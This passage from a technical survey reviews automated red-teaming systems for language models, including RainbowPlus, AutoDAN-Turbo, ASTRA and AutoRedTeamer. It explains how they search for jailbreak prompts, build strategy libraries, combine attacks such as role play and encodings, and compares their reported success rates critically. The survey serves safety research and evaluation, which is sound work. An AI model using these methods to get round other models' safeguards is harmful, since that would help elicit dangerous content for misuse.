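The QD-score stays the same because it counts only the best prompt in each cell. The 27 extra prompts may be useful as training data for the target, and as parents they might eventually produce a prompt for the fourth cell. Until then, the developer learns nothing new from the archive about fraud with misspellings.

Dang and colleagues ran RainbowPlus for 1,000 iterations with 20 rewrites in each, for up to 20,000 candidates, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker. They tested four targets of 7 to 9 billion parameters, starting from six sets of seed prompts. RainbowPlus's full collections had success rates between 40% and 89%, compared with 3% to 64% for Rainbow Teaming's archives. RainbowPlus took less time than Rainbow Teaming on two of the targets and more on the other two. On Gemma 2, it took an average of 8.4 hours, while Rainbow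 Teaming took 1.2.

The RainbowPlus abstract reports 10,418 prompts and a 95.55% success rate on the target Ministral 8B, compared with 100 prompts and 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. The prompt count is for RainbowPlus's full collection, but the success rate is for a version that reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The full collection from the same seeds succeeded 87% of the time. The diversity score is about 0.84 for both methods on this target, but Dang and colleagues computed it from single-word overlap on the version with one prompt per cell, so it's unclear how many of the 10,418 prompts are near-copies of each other.

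The RainbowPlus paper also includes a test on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 specific harmful requests, with ten rewrites per request. A request counted as a success if any of its rewrites worked. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% over 12 targets, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that retrieves strategies from a library. Nearly the whole lead comes from one target, Llama 2 7B Chat, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo scored 36.3%. Over the other 11 targets, the two averages differ by 0.3 points.

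Dang and colleagues copied the rival methods' results on the ten open models from earlier papers, and ran AutoDAN-Turbo themselves only on the two closed models. Its success rate was slightly lower than RainbowPlus's on GPT-4o Mini (26.8% against 29.0%) but much higher on GPT-4.1 Nano (20.5% against 6.0%). RainbowPlus was about nine times faster, averaging 1.45 hours against 13.5. The evidence from this benchmark is therefore stronger for RainbowPlus's speed advantage than for a higher success rate.

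### How strong the rerun baselines were

All three groups reran Rainbow Teaming themselves, without the original rewriting prompts, which Samvelyan and colleagues had withheld. Their versions were much weaker.

| Who ran Rainbow Teaming | Attacker | Target | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-chat 7B | about 95% |
| Toh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 54% |
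| Pala and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 49% |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the evaluators were successive versions of Llama Guard and the risk categories changed. Still, the gap between the first two rows is about twice the gain that Toh and colleagues report for their memory. They could not reproduce the original results, which they attribute mainly to their smaller attacker. The experiments show that memory, filtering and larger cells help a small attacker. It is unknown whether these changes would help a 70-billion-parameter attacker, which could gain at most five more points on this target.

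Ferret appeared in the peer-reviewed Findings of EMNLP. Ruby Teaming and RainbowPlus circulated as preprints. Other researchers have since rerun RainbowPlus in the comparison with ToxSearch-S described below.

### Labels built into the prompt

Ferret's filter checks risk categories but not attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) avoids the need to check by assembling prompts from labelled parts. Each stored attack is a short record of a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. The search mutates this record instead of the text, and a program uses templates to turn the record into a prompt. If the record specifies a hypothetical framing and a letter cipher, the prompt contains both.

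The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. A run consisted of 30 generations of 30 attacks, or 900 queries to the target. Runs against Devstral, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, had only 20 generations. The judge was a simple check for refusal phrases. It gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 0.8 or 1.0 for compliance, with no stated difference between those two scores.

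| Target | Best score | Strategies that reached compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral | 1.0 | all six |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | hypothetical, multi-turn framing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | direct, multi-turn framing |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | none |

GPT-4o-mini refused the direct requests that worked on Gemini. Mitra argues that such a map helps a defender more than a single safety score would. This is an advantage of fixed labels, since the rows mean the same thing for every target. He also suggests that Claude's ambiguous responses left the search with too little to guide it. If every cell scores 0.4, no attack is a better starting point than another.

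These profiles are only tentative evidence about the models. Every prompt contained the same generic placeholder instead of a specific harmful request. "Multi-turn" describes a framing within a single message, since the program queried the target only once per attack. In a manual check of 50 responses, the judge was wrong about 12% of the time, mostly because it labeled ambiguous responses as refusals. Claude's uniform score of 0.4 may partly reflect the limits of a phrase check. Mitra, the paper's sole author, ran no rival method and cautions that a larger search might succeed against Claude. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replaces prompt length with harm category and the phrase check with a language model judge.

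Coverage was 36 of 216 cells, or 16.7%. Many of the others may be impossible to fill. The request never changed, so the template and encoding largely determined the prompt's length. Without the length feature, the archive would have 36 cells in total, and the ten or more combinations of strategy and encoding that Mitra found for each target would cover at least 28% of them.

### Categories discovered during the search

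In all of these designs, someone lists the categories before the search starts. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, introduced ToxSearch-S, which forms its categories during the search. It extends ToxSearch, an evolutionary search that rewrites a single pool of prompts to make a target's responses more toxic. The toxicity score comes from Perspective, a Google service that rates text for rudeness, threats and similar qualities, so a calmly worded set of dangerous instructions could score low.

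ToxSearch-S sorts the pool into groups of similar prompts, which it calls species. The distance between prompts $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = 0.7\cdot\frac{1 - e_u\cdot e_v}{2} \;+\; 0.3\cdot\frac{\lVert s_u - s_v\rVert}{\sqrt{8}}$$

Here $e$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt's meaning, and $s$ holds Perspective's eight scores for the target's response. Each group's leader is its highest-scoring member. The search handles a new prompt as follows.

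1. Measure its distance to every leader.
2. If the nearest leader is closer than 0.25, put the prompt in that leader's group, and make it the leader if it scores higher.
3. Otherwise, put it in a reserve pool of up to 500 prompts.
4. When at least five reserve prompts are close enough to one leader among them, turn them into a new group.

Each group holds up to 25 prompts. The search merges groups whose leaders come within 0.25 of each other and stops drawing parents from a group that has gone seven rounds without improving.

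In the January short paper, the highest toxicity score over five runs of 50 generations was 0.73, compared with 0.47 for plain ToxSearch. The paper had no archive method as a baseline. Shelar and Desell added one in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) by running RainbowPlus themselves. They ran each method seven times, evaluating about 1,000 prompts per run, with Llama 3.1 8B as both attacker and target.

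The earlier advantage did not reappear. ToxSearch-S now had the lowest median peak of the three methods, although the differences in peak were not statistically significant. Its best score so far was significantly lower over the course of the search. Shelar and Desell call this lower "cumulative search pressure", but for a red team it means the method found toxic responses more slowly.

Shelar and Desell measured variety on the 50 most toxic prompts from each run. RainbowPlus had the widest spread of meanings, and each of its runs beat every run of the other two methods. ToxSearch-S had more clusters, defined in this test as sets of at least three closely similar prompts. More clusters need not mean more kinds of attack, because 50 very different prompts would form no clusters at all. ToxSearch-S also did not significantly beat plain ToxSearch on either measure, so the experiment doesn't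 show that grouping improved variety. The search was short, at about 1,000 prompts, compared with up to 20,000 when Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming. Shelar and Desell expect groups to need longer to mature.

With discovered categories, a prompt that fits no existing group can start a new one, whereas a fixed grid must force it into an existing cell or discard it. Discovered categories also remove the need to write examples by hand for each attack style. A prompt's group depends on the prompt and the response, so it can't be wrong in the way that Rainbow Teaming's labels can.

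However, the designer still decides what counts as different by choosing the distance formula. In the seed prompts, the typical distance was 0.311, and the target's responses contributed only about 2% of that despite their weight of 0.3. The first groups therefore reflected mainly what the prompts were about. Two prompts on the same topic could fall in the same group even if one used role play and the other an appeal to authority. The formula's settings also affected the number of groups. The same 100 seeds formed no groups when the formula used only the prompts' meaning, seven with the chosen weights, and ten with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

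The bigger loss is that results are harder to compare. A list of discovered groups has no fixed total, so coverage can't be calculated and a missing kind of attack doesn't show up as an empty cell. Seven runs with identical settings ended with between 14 and 34 groups. Shelar and Desell also spread the work over four parallel processes, which cut the median running time from 12.8 to 4.0 hours. Those runs ended with 27 to 52 groups, but peak toxicity did not reliably increase. The most toxic groups also had different themes from run to run. A developer could not use such counts to tell whether one target has more weaknesses than another, a comparison that Mitra's fixed rows allow at least in principle.

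Developers could combine the two approaches by letting the search form its own groups and then sorting the prompts into a fixed grid. The grid would make coverage comparable between runs, and groups that fit none of its cells would be candidates for new categories. Shelar and Desell did not try this. Their comparison measured variety only through embeddings, so it does not show how many of RainbowPlus's risk categories and attack styles ToxSearch-S would have covered.

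## AutoDAN-Turbo: a strategy library searched by the target's response

AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores descriptions of what made one prompt work better than another, whereas the archives described so far store finished prompts. It retrieves the descriptions based on the target's latest response. The paper presents the method as a way to discover attack strategies without starting from a list of styles that people wrote.

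Besides the attacker, the target and the judge, the system has a summarizer, a language model that describes strategies. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5, giving higher scores to responses that someone could use to cause harm. Gemma 7B is the judge throughout. In the main experiments, either Gemma 7B or Llama 3 70B is both the attacker and the summarizer.

### What the library stores

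Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text information that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. Suppose two prompts make the same harmful request, and their responses score 2 and 7. The summarizer reads both prompts and both responses, then names what the higher-scoring prompt did differently and defines it in one sentence. The library stores this description with the two prompts and the score gain, here 5. The attacker uses the higher-scoring prompt as an example to imitate.

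Each entry also has a key for retrieval, an embedding of the weaker response (the one that scored 2). The attacker needs a strategy when the target has just refused or given a vague answer. If that response resembles a stored one, the change that worked before may work again, even if the new request is about something else.

The recorded gain is weak evidence for the strategy because it comes from a single comparison. The two prompts can differ in several ways, so the strategy the summarizer describes may not be what raised the score, and the system does not test it separately before storing it. The gain also depends on the starting score. A change that raises the score from 1 to 7 records a gain of 6 but falls short of the 8.5 that ends an attack, while a change from 6 to 9 succeeds and records a gain of only 3.

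### Building the library

In the warm-up stage, the attacker attempts each of 50 harmful requests up to 150 times without any strategies. The system then draws random pairs of attempts at the same request. When one scored higher than the other, the summarizer describes the difference, and the system adds it to the library unless it is already there.

The running stage uses the 400 requests in HarmBench. The attacker goes through them five times, again with up to 150 attempts per request.

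1. Write the first prompt without a strategy, since there is no response to look up yet.
2. Send the prompt to the target and score the response. Stop if the score is above 8.5.
3. Retrieve strategies whose keys resemble the response.
4. Write a new prompt with those strategies in the attacker's instructions.
5. If the score rises from one attempt to the next, have the summarizer look for a new strategy in the difference.

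For the final test, Liu and colleagues freeze the library and run the attacker on HarmBench again. The attacker has already practised on these requests, so the library may contain prompts that worked for those same requests.

### What retrieval does to reuse and variety

To choose $k$ strategies, the system finds the $2k$ entries whose keys are most similar to the target's latest response. It then keeps the $k$ entries with the largest gains. With $k = 2$ and five entries in the library, the choice could look like this:

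| Similarity to the response | Score gain | Among the four nearest | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1 | yes | no |
| 0.88 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 0.85 | 2 | yes | no |
| 0.80 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 8 | no | no |

The entry with the largest gain, 8, never enters the comparison because its key is too different. The most similar entry does enter, but loses because its gain is only 1. The attacker's instructions then depend on the largest gain among the chosen entries:

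| Largest gain | Instruction to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Use only this strategy and imitate its example |
| From 2 to 5 | Use or combine the chosen strategies with gains in this range |
| Below 2 | Avoid these strategies and find a different one |
| No entry found | Use any method |

In the example, the attacker receives only the entry with gain 6, and the entry with gain 4 drops out. With $k = 3$, all five entries would be candidates, and the attacker would receive only the one with gain 8. A small change in $k$ can therefore replace everything in the instructions.

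This rule favours reuse, because when the largest gain among the chosen entries is above 5, the method uses only the entry with that gain. Models often refuse in stock phrases, so refusals to many different requests could match the same few keys and retrieve the same strategy. The recorded gain also stays the same when the target changes.

Variety comes mostly from the weaker cases, in which the attacker has to combine strategies or look for a new one. The library stores only strategies that raised the score, so even the ones the attacker must avoid helped a little. Changes that lowered the score aren't recorded, so the attacker can't use the library to avoid them.

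The paper also reports that the models generated text deterministically. If this were strictly true, the attacker would get stuck in the test stage, because the same strategy for the same request would produce the same prompt, the same refusal and the same lookup. All warm-up attempts at one request would also be identical. There must have been some randomness in practice, and the variety of the attacks depends on how much there was.

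### Results on HarmBench

A separate classifier, not used in the search, labels each response as a success or failure. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests against GPT-4-1106-turbo, a model from 2023. Rainbow Teaming, which Liu and colleagues ran with eight attack styles, succeeded on 51.7%. Averaged over eight targets, the success rate was 57.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming.

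These percentages are now dated, and they varied widely by target. The same attacker succeeded on 34% to 47% of requests against the three Llama 2-chat models. With Gemma 7B as the attacker, the rate was 3.0% against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1, slightly below PAIR's 4.8% and 2.8%. Attacker size mattered little, since Gemma 7B averaged 56.4% over the eight targets. The comparison includes no trained attacker.

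Liu and colleagues then added seven human-designed strategies from published papers. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, adding them at the start raised success against GPT-4-1106-turbo from 88.5% to 90.2%, and adding them after 3,000 attempts without a new strategy raised it to 93.4%. The late addition also increased the library from 56 entries to 70, seven more than the number added, so the outside strategies restarted a stalled search. This limits the claim of open-ended discovery, at least with this attacker.

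The corresponding result for Gemma 7B is hard to interpret because the paper gives two baselines for the same target. The success rate without added strategies is 83.8% in the main results but 73.8% in the table for this experiment. Adding the human-designed strategies late gave 81.9%, which is either about eight points higher than the baseline or about two points lower.

### How much the library contributes

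One ablation replaces the judge's numerical scores with a verdict of better, worse or about the same. After 8,000 queries, this version succeeded on 34.4% of requests against Llama 3 70B, compared with 38.8% for the original, and on 33.9% against Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%. Liu and colleagues point out that without scores the system cannot rank improvements by size, but the small loss suggests that this ranking is not essential.

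Another experiment varied the number of queries during the running stage. At 10 queries per request, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 6% to 20% of requests across seven targets, about the same as competing methods. At 25 queries it had the highest success rate on all seven, and at 125 it reached 35% to 66%. PAIR and TAP, which extends PAIR's revisions into a branching search, stopped improving by 25 queries. With a finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per success, not counting the queries used to build the library.

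Neither experiment tests AutoDAN-Turbo without its library. PAIR and TAP plateau, which suggests that repeated attempts alone would not produce the same rise, but those methods also differ from AutoDAN-Turbo in other ways.

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later system, provides a more direct test. It also stores described strategies, but it uses the harmful request as the key instead of the target's response, so the attacker can consult the library before its first attempt. The library has separate sections for methods that succeeded, came close or failed, and the attacker normally sees three entries from each. Liu, Chen and colleagues switched off parts of the system and measured average success on HarmBench against five targets, with 10 queries per request.

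| Version of ASTRA | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9% |
| No section for failed methods | 65.4% |
| Raw attack logs instead of described strategies | 61.7% |
| No section for successful methods | 58.6% |
| No retrieval | 48.5% |

Retrieval adds 23 points here. Raw logs alone provide 13 of them, so more than half of the benefit comes from having past experience in any form, and the rest comes from describing it well. The failed methods account for about six points, which suggests that AutoDAN-Turbo would perform better if it recorded them.

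The exact figures may not carry over to a library with a different key. GPT-4o also guided ASTRA's search and judged which attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed 92.5% of a sample of 200 successes, so using GPT-4o for both probably inflated the success rates only slightly. ASTRA's comparison with other methods does not include AutoDAN-Turbo, and it remains unclear which key works better.

### Moving a library to other models and requests

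To test transfer, Liu and colleagues used Llama 2-chat 7B to build a library of 21 strategies, then froze it and tried it with seven attackers on seven targets. The original attacker succeeded on 27.5% of requests against the original target and on 31.8% to 48.0% against the others. The six other attackers succeeded on 32% to 34% of requests against the original target. The strategies therefore remain usable when the attacker or the target changes. But the experiment didn't include a version with an empty library, so part of the success may come from stronger attackers and weaker targets.

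When the library could keep growing, it stayed at 21 strategies against every new target with the original attacker, but grew to between 23 and 35 with other attackers. This is discouraging for a developer who wants new attacks after each round of safety training, because changing the target alone produced no new strategies. However, the original attacker, Llama 2-chat 7B, is weak, and a better one might respond differently to a new target. The library's growth raised success by at most 4.9 points.

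Library size seems to matter less than one would expect. Gemma 7B averaged 48.9% over the seven targets with the borrowed library of 21 strategies and 52.5% with its own library of 73, a gain of only 3.6 points. However, different models built the two libraries, so they may differ in quality as well as size.

ASTRA's results also depend on which attacker model uses the library. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.5, which had built the library, succeeded on 86% of requests with a frozen copy, while Gemini 2 Flash succeeded on 60% with the same copy.

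Liu and colleagues also tested their libraries on harmful requests from four other studies. The success rate fell by less than 4%, so the HarmBench results do not depend much on practice with the same requests.

### Are 73 strategies really 73 different ones?

AutoDAN-Turbo relies on the summarizer to prevent duplicates. The summarizer's instructions include the names and definitions of strategies already in the library, and it should return an existing entry when a prompt uses one of them. If it treats two descriptions of one method as different, both enter the library as separate strategies. In the paper's worked example, the attacker receives "Scenario-Based Role Play" and "Hypothetical Scenarios" as separate strategies, though both place the request in an invented situation.

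Liu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. They measured how similar the attack prompts are, which gave the following results for Gemma 7B:

| Prompts compared | BLEU | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for the same request | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| One each for 100 different requests | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Prompts for different requests are less similar, as expected, because they are about different things. The similarity between prompts for the same request is more relevant, but like Self-BLEU it does not measure whether the strategies differ.

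The other evidence comes from five people outside the author team, who read 20 attack prompts and chose the strategy that best described each one. The wrong options were other strategies from the library with similar wording. Their choices agreed with Gemma 7B's labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the labels are informative, but the check covers only 20 cases. Because the wrong options were selected for similar wording, it would also miss two strategies that mean the same thing in different words.

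The summarizer's instructions also list 40 names for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or emotion, and allow the summarizer to use a name when a prompt fits it. This weakens the claim that the system works without predefined strategies. The attacker's instructions don't include the list during the warm-up, so the attacker may have arrived at those techniques without it. Later, its instructions do include the names and definitions the summarizer produced, which could steer it towards familiar kinds of persuasion.

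Liu, Chen and colleagues tested for duplicates by merging entries whose embedding similarity exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, merging removed a quarter of the 134 successful strategies, 18% of the near misses and 32% of the failures. At 0.95, it removed almost none. They conclude that most entries are unique, which is fair, but the number of distinct strategies depends on the threshold.

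An outside list of tactics would give a more stable count. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 published tactics and calculates

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be 4. If it used one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be about 1.2. Applied to AutoDAN-Turbo, this would measure how many kinds of attack the system uses in practice, which the 73 entries in its library do not reveal.

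### Independent runs and successors

Other teams have found a smaller advantage for AutoDAN-Turbo than the original paper did. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) ran AutoDAN-Turbo and three other attacks on four small open models, then tested the resulting prompts on ten models that had not been used to write them. AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts succeeded 51.3% of the time, TAP's 52.4%, and those of PAP, which applies human-designed persuasion techniques, 69.9%. In the original HarmBench comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo had far outperformed both TAP and PAP. But the later test reused finished prompts, so AutoDAN-Turbo could not look up strategies based on the new models' responses, which may be its main strength.

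Success rates on newer closed models are also far below 88.5%, as the RainbowPlus team's runs showed. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) reports 21.2% on o4-mini, using the published library and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses AutoDAN-Turbo as a baseline with two rounds per request, while the original allowed up to 150, so a low score in that setting would be weak evidence about the full method.

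Liu and Xiao, who worked on the original system, kept the library and changed how the attacker uses it. In best-of-N, the attacker writes N prompts from the same retrieved strategies and keeps the one with the highest-scoring response. Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies by trying them one at a time, keeping the W best results, adding another strategy to each, and again keeping the best W.

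| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | Best of 8 | Beam search, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

The original system evidently did not make full use of its library. Liu and Xiao take the result on o4-mini as a sign that combining strategies matters most against well-defended models. However, some of beam search's lead may come from making at least nine times as many attempts. Best-of-8 sends eight prompts to the target per turn. Beam search with W = 8 chooses from at least nine strategies, so it sends eight prompts for the single strategies and at least 64 for the pairs.

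Several later systems change what enters the library. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) stores attack procedures, which it calls skills, and validates new ones before adding them. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) keeps a single written guide to choosing attack tools and compares revisions with the current version on cases held out from the search. Both address a weakness of AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores a strategy after one comparison. A single guide also removes the need for retrieval, but developers lose the list of separate strategies that they could inspect and count.

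*RedDarwin* (2026) gives its skills to coding agents, which can rewrite them in response to the target. With at most 10 queries per request, it found an average of 2.6 distinct skills that succeeded on the same request. This number is more useful to a developer than the size of the library, because blocking one skill would leave the others working. The two agents in the experiment benefited unequally from the skills, which *RedDarwin* attributes to differences in their ability to select and adapt them.

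## AutoRedTeamer: a library that adds attacks from published research

AutoDAN-Turbo's search had stalled, but its library began to grow again after its developers added seven strategies from published papers. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) automates the addition of published attacks. One agent reads recent papers and turns the attacks in them into code. Another chooses which attacks to use on each harmful request. Both agents use models with fixed weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code for new attacks, and Mixtral 8x22B does nearly everything else.

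### From a paper to a library entry

The library starts with four human-designed attacks: PAIR, an encoding attack, a set of human-written jailbreaks, and a single, stronger prompt written by an expert. The first agent then adds more attacks.

1. Search a database of research papers for work on jailbreaking from the past year, and retrieve the abstracts.
2. Score each paper for novelty, difference from the attacks already in the library, and reported success.
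3. Write proposals based on the high-scoring papers. Some reproduce a published attack, and others combine ideas from several papers.
4. Implement each proposal as a program that takes a test prompt and returns a modified one.
5. Try the program on a few HarmBench requests. If more than 30% succeed, add it to the library. Otherwise, revise the code.

Each entry in this library is a program, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker has to write each new prompt from a short description and an example. A program can apply an encoding exactly, even if the attacker model would make mistakes writing the encoded text.

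The 30% threshold causes two problems. In the published pseudocode, the agent validates new attacks on the current target, so a robust target makes it harder to add attacks to the library. The whole system succeeds only 28% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so hardly any single attack would pass there. The threshold also applies to each attack alone, although Zhou and colleagues find that most of the combinations the system reuses include attacks with low individual success rates.

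Most of the attacks that AutoRedTeamer added were familiar methods. The paper's main text reports eight added attacks, while its appendix describes 13. At least four of these share a name with one of Rainbow Teaming's attack styles, such as role play, and two more come from other papers. Zhou and colleagues credit the system itself with two, which use cultural references and reasoning puzzles.

### Choosing attacks from memory

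The second agent picks an attack for a test prompt, applies it and sends the result to the target. If the target refuses, the agent can apply another attack on top of the first. Its memory records which attacks it used on similar prompts, how often each attack and combination has succeeded and how many queries each used, and what it has already tried on the current prompt. The agent is instructed to favour attacks with fewer than ten attempts, so that new attacks are tested enough to be judged fairly.

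These success rates change with use, unlike AutoDAN-Turbo's recorded gains. An attack that stops working will eventually lose its place, but this can take many attempts if the rates cover its whole history. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, 20 straight failures would lower the recorded rate only from 80% to 67%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the memory by removing it, with GPT-4o as the target.

| How the agent chooses attacks | ASR | Queries per test |
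|---|---|---|
| With memory | 69% | 16 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

The memory adds 26 points and cuts the number of queries by a third. Choosing attacks at random works much worse than using the encoding attack alone, which succeeds 39% of the time against GPT-4o. Badly matched attacks apparently make each other less effective, so a larger library helps only if the agent can choose well from it.

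### Results on HarmBench

The main comparison uses 240 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. None of the methods trains the attacker.

| ASR | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 71% | 0% |
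| Expert's prompt alone | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |

The caption of the original table is wrong to say that AutoRedTeamer has a higher ASR at a lower cost for all models. AutoDAN-Turbo has a higher ASR on GPT-4o and the same ASR on Mixtral. With 240 requests, the seven-point gap on GPT-4o could be due to chance, but the 15-point gap on Llama 3.1 70B is too large for that.

AutoRedTeamer's clearest advantage is on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where its attack success rate is 28% and no other search method exceeds 5%. However, half of that 28% may come from one entry in the initial library, the expert's prompt, which reaches 14% on its own.

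Rainbow Teaming scores low here, but its developers did not build it to elicit behaviours that someone has specified in advance.

All four targets date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages no longer describe leading models.

### How much the new attacks add

Zhou and colleagues also ran the system on Llama 3.1 70B with parts of the library removed. With the full library, the success rate was 82% in the paper's tables but 86% in its text. The rate was 78% with only the attacks that the first agent had added, and 75% with only the original human-designed attacks.

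The system evidently works with only the added attacks, which is a good result for automatic implementation. But adding them to the original library raises its success rate by only seven points, about the most that chance could produce with 240 requests.

Zhou and colleagues then applied each of the best combinations from the memory to every request. The expert's prompt combined with the encoding attack succeeded 83% of the time, about the same as the full system. Both attacks were in the library from the start. On this target, a developer who already knew that pair could have matched AutoRedTeamer without importing anything or choosing attacks for each request, but the system still had to discover the pair. The 83% slightly overstates the pair's success rate because it is the best result of ten combinations on the same benchmark.

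### When a prepared library pays for itself

AutoDAN-Turbo needs a long preparation but few queries afterwards. The paper gives its cost on Llama 3.1 70B as 60,000 queries to build the library and 8 for each test. AutoRedTeamer's figures are 82 and 14. After $n$ tests, the total costs are equal when

$$60{,}000 + 8n = 82 + 14n, \qquad n = \frac{59{,}918}{6} \approx 9{,}986$$

AutoDAN-Turbo therefore uses fewer total queries than AutoRedTeamer only after about 10,000 tests. For the 240 requests in the experiment, AutoDAN-Turbo needed 61,920 queries and AutoRedTeamer needed 3,442. On GPT-4o, where AutoDAN-Turbo uses 6 queries per test and AutoRedTeamer uses 16, the break-even point is about 6,000 tests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet there is no break-even point, because AutoDAN-Turbo uses 258 queries per test and AutoRedTeamer uses 12.

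These calculations assume that the library stays useful. If a developer updates the target every 5,000 tests and has to rebuild the library each time, AutoDAN-Turbo will never catch up on Llama 3.1 70B.

Zhou and colleagues report 82 language model calls during attack integration, which is hard to believe as a full count. That is about ten calls for each of the eight new attacks, and every validation prompt needs one call to the target and one to the judge. Even if validation used all the calls, each attack would have been tested on only five prompts. An attack with a true success rate of 15% would then pass the 30% threshold about one time in six. Either the validation was very rough or the 82 calls leave some of it out. An undercount would hardly affect the comparison, since the break-even point would still be about 8,600 tests if preparation took 100 times as many calls.

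The 82 also excludes the work of the researchers who discovered the attacks. AutoRedTeamer needs few resources to build its library partly because they had already done that work.

The 60,000 figure looks like a ceiling for one pass rather than a measured total, because it equals HarmBench's 400 requests multiplied by AutoDAN-Turbo's limit of 150 attempts. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used between 89 and 794 attempts to build AutoDAN-Turbo libraries for AI agents. If 800 queries were enough for HarmBench too, the break-even point would drop to about 120 tests. A library built with so few queries would probably be weaker, however, because in the original experiments AutoDAN-Turbo's success rose steadily with the number of queries allowed.

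The paper's abstract also claims a 46% reduction in computation. This matches the difference in queries per test on Llama 3.1 70B, where PAIR used 26 and AutoRedTeamer used 14. But AutoRedTeamer took longer to run, at 4 hours 25 minutes compared with 1 hour 36 minutes for PAIR.

### Starting from 314 risk categories

AutoRedTeamer can also write its own requests. Zhou and colleagues gave it the names of 314 risk categories from the AIR taxonomy, which draws on government regulations and company policies. The system broke each category into scenarios, wrote test prompts and refined them with its attacks. A separate check replaced prompts that no longer fit their category.

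The baseline was AIR-Bench, a fixed set of prompts that people curated for the same categories. Against Llama 3 8B, AutoRedTeamer's prompts succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench's. That gap is unsurprising, because AutoRedTeamer revises its prompts based on the target's responses.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. Zhou and colleagues claim in the abstract that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated benchmarks, but they support this with a plot of prompt embeddings for three of the taxonomy's 43 broader categories. In the plot, AutoRedTeamer's prompts spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's and more widely than PAIR's. They report no numerical measure of this spread. The figure of 314 categories doesn't measure coverage either, since the system received every category as an input. A fairer test would count the categories in which AutoRedTeamer found a successful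 attack and the kinds of attack that worked in each.

### Importing and recombining

AutoRedTeamer has two ways to keep producing new attacks when a target changes. Suppose safety training makes the target resist each of 12 attacks in a library. The second agent can immediately start trying the 132 ordered pairs of different attacks, and some may work because the target wasn't trained on the combinations. If the target has learned to recognise a harmful request under any of these disguises, the pairs will fail too.

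A newly published method may get past a target that existing attacks no longer work on. But the library can import an attack only after someone has discovered and published it, and the target's developers can read the same paper. Recombining existing attacks therefore suits the days after an update, with importing more suitable in the months that follow, once those attacks have stopped working. A new combination of old attacks may also count as new by its wording but not by its attack style.

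*AgenticRed* (2026) takes recombination further by having a language model program new red-teaming systems, starting from an archive of systems that people designed. The best performer in each generation joins the archive. This can produce new combinations without waiting for publications, but it doesn't search for ideas outside the archive and the model's own knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues call AutoRedTeamer a lifelong system, but their experiments do not follow it over time. The library grew before the evaluation, and they did not update any of the target models. The closest they came was adding three defences to Llama 3.1 70B. AutoRedTeamer's attack success rate fell from 82% to 74%, 54% and 39%, while PAIR's fell from 60% to 48%, 36% and 7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute AutoRedTeamer's smaller drop to combinations of attacks, so the result supports combining attacks but does not test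 the benefit of adding new ones from published research.

### Evidence on importing from another system

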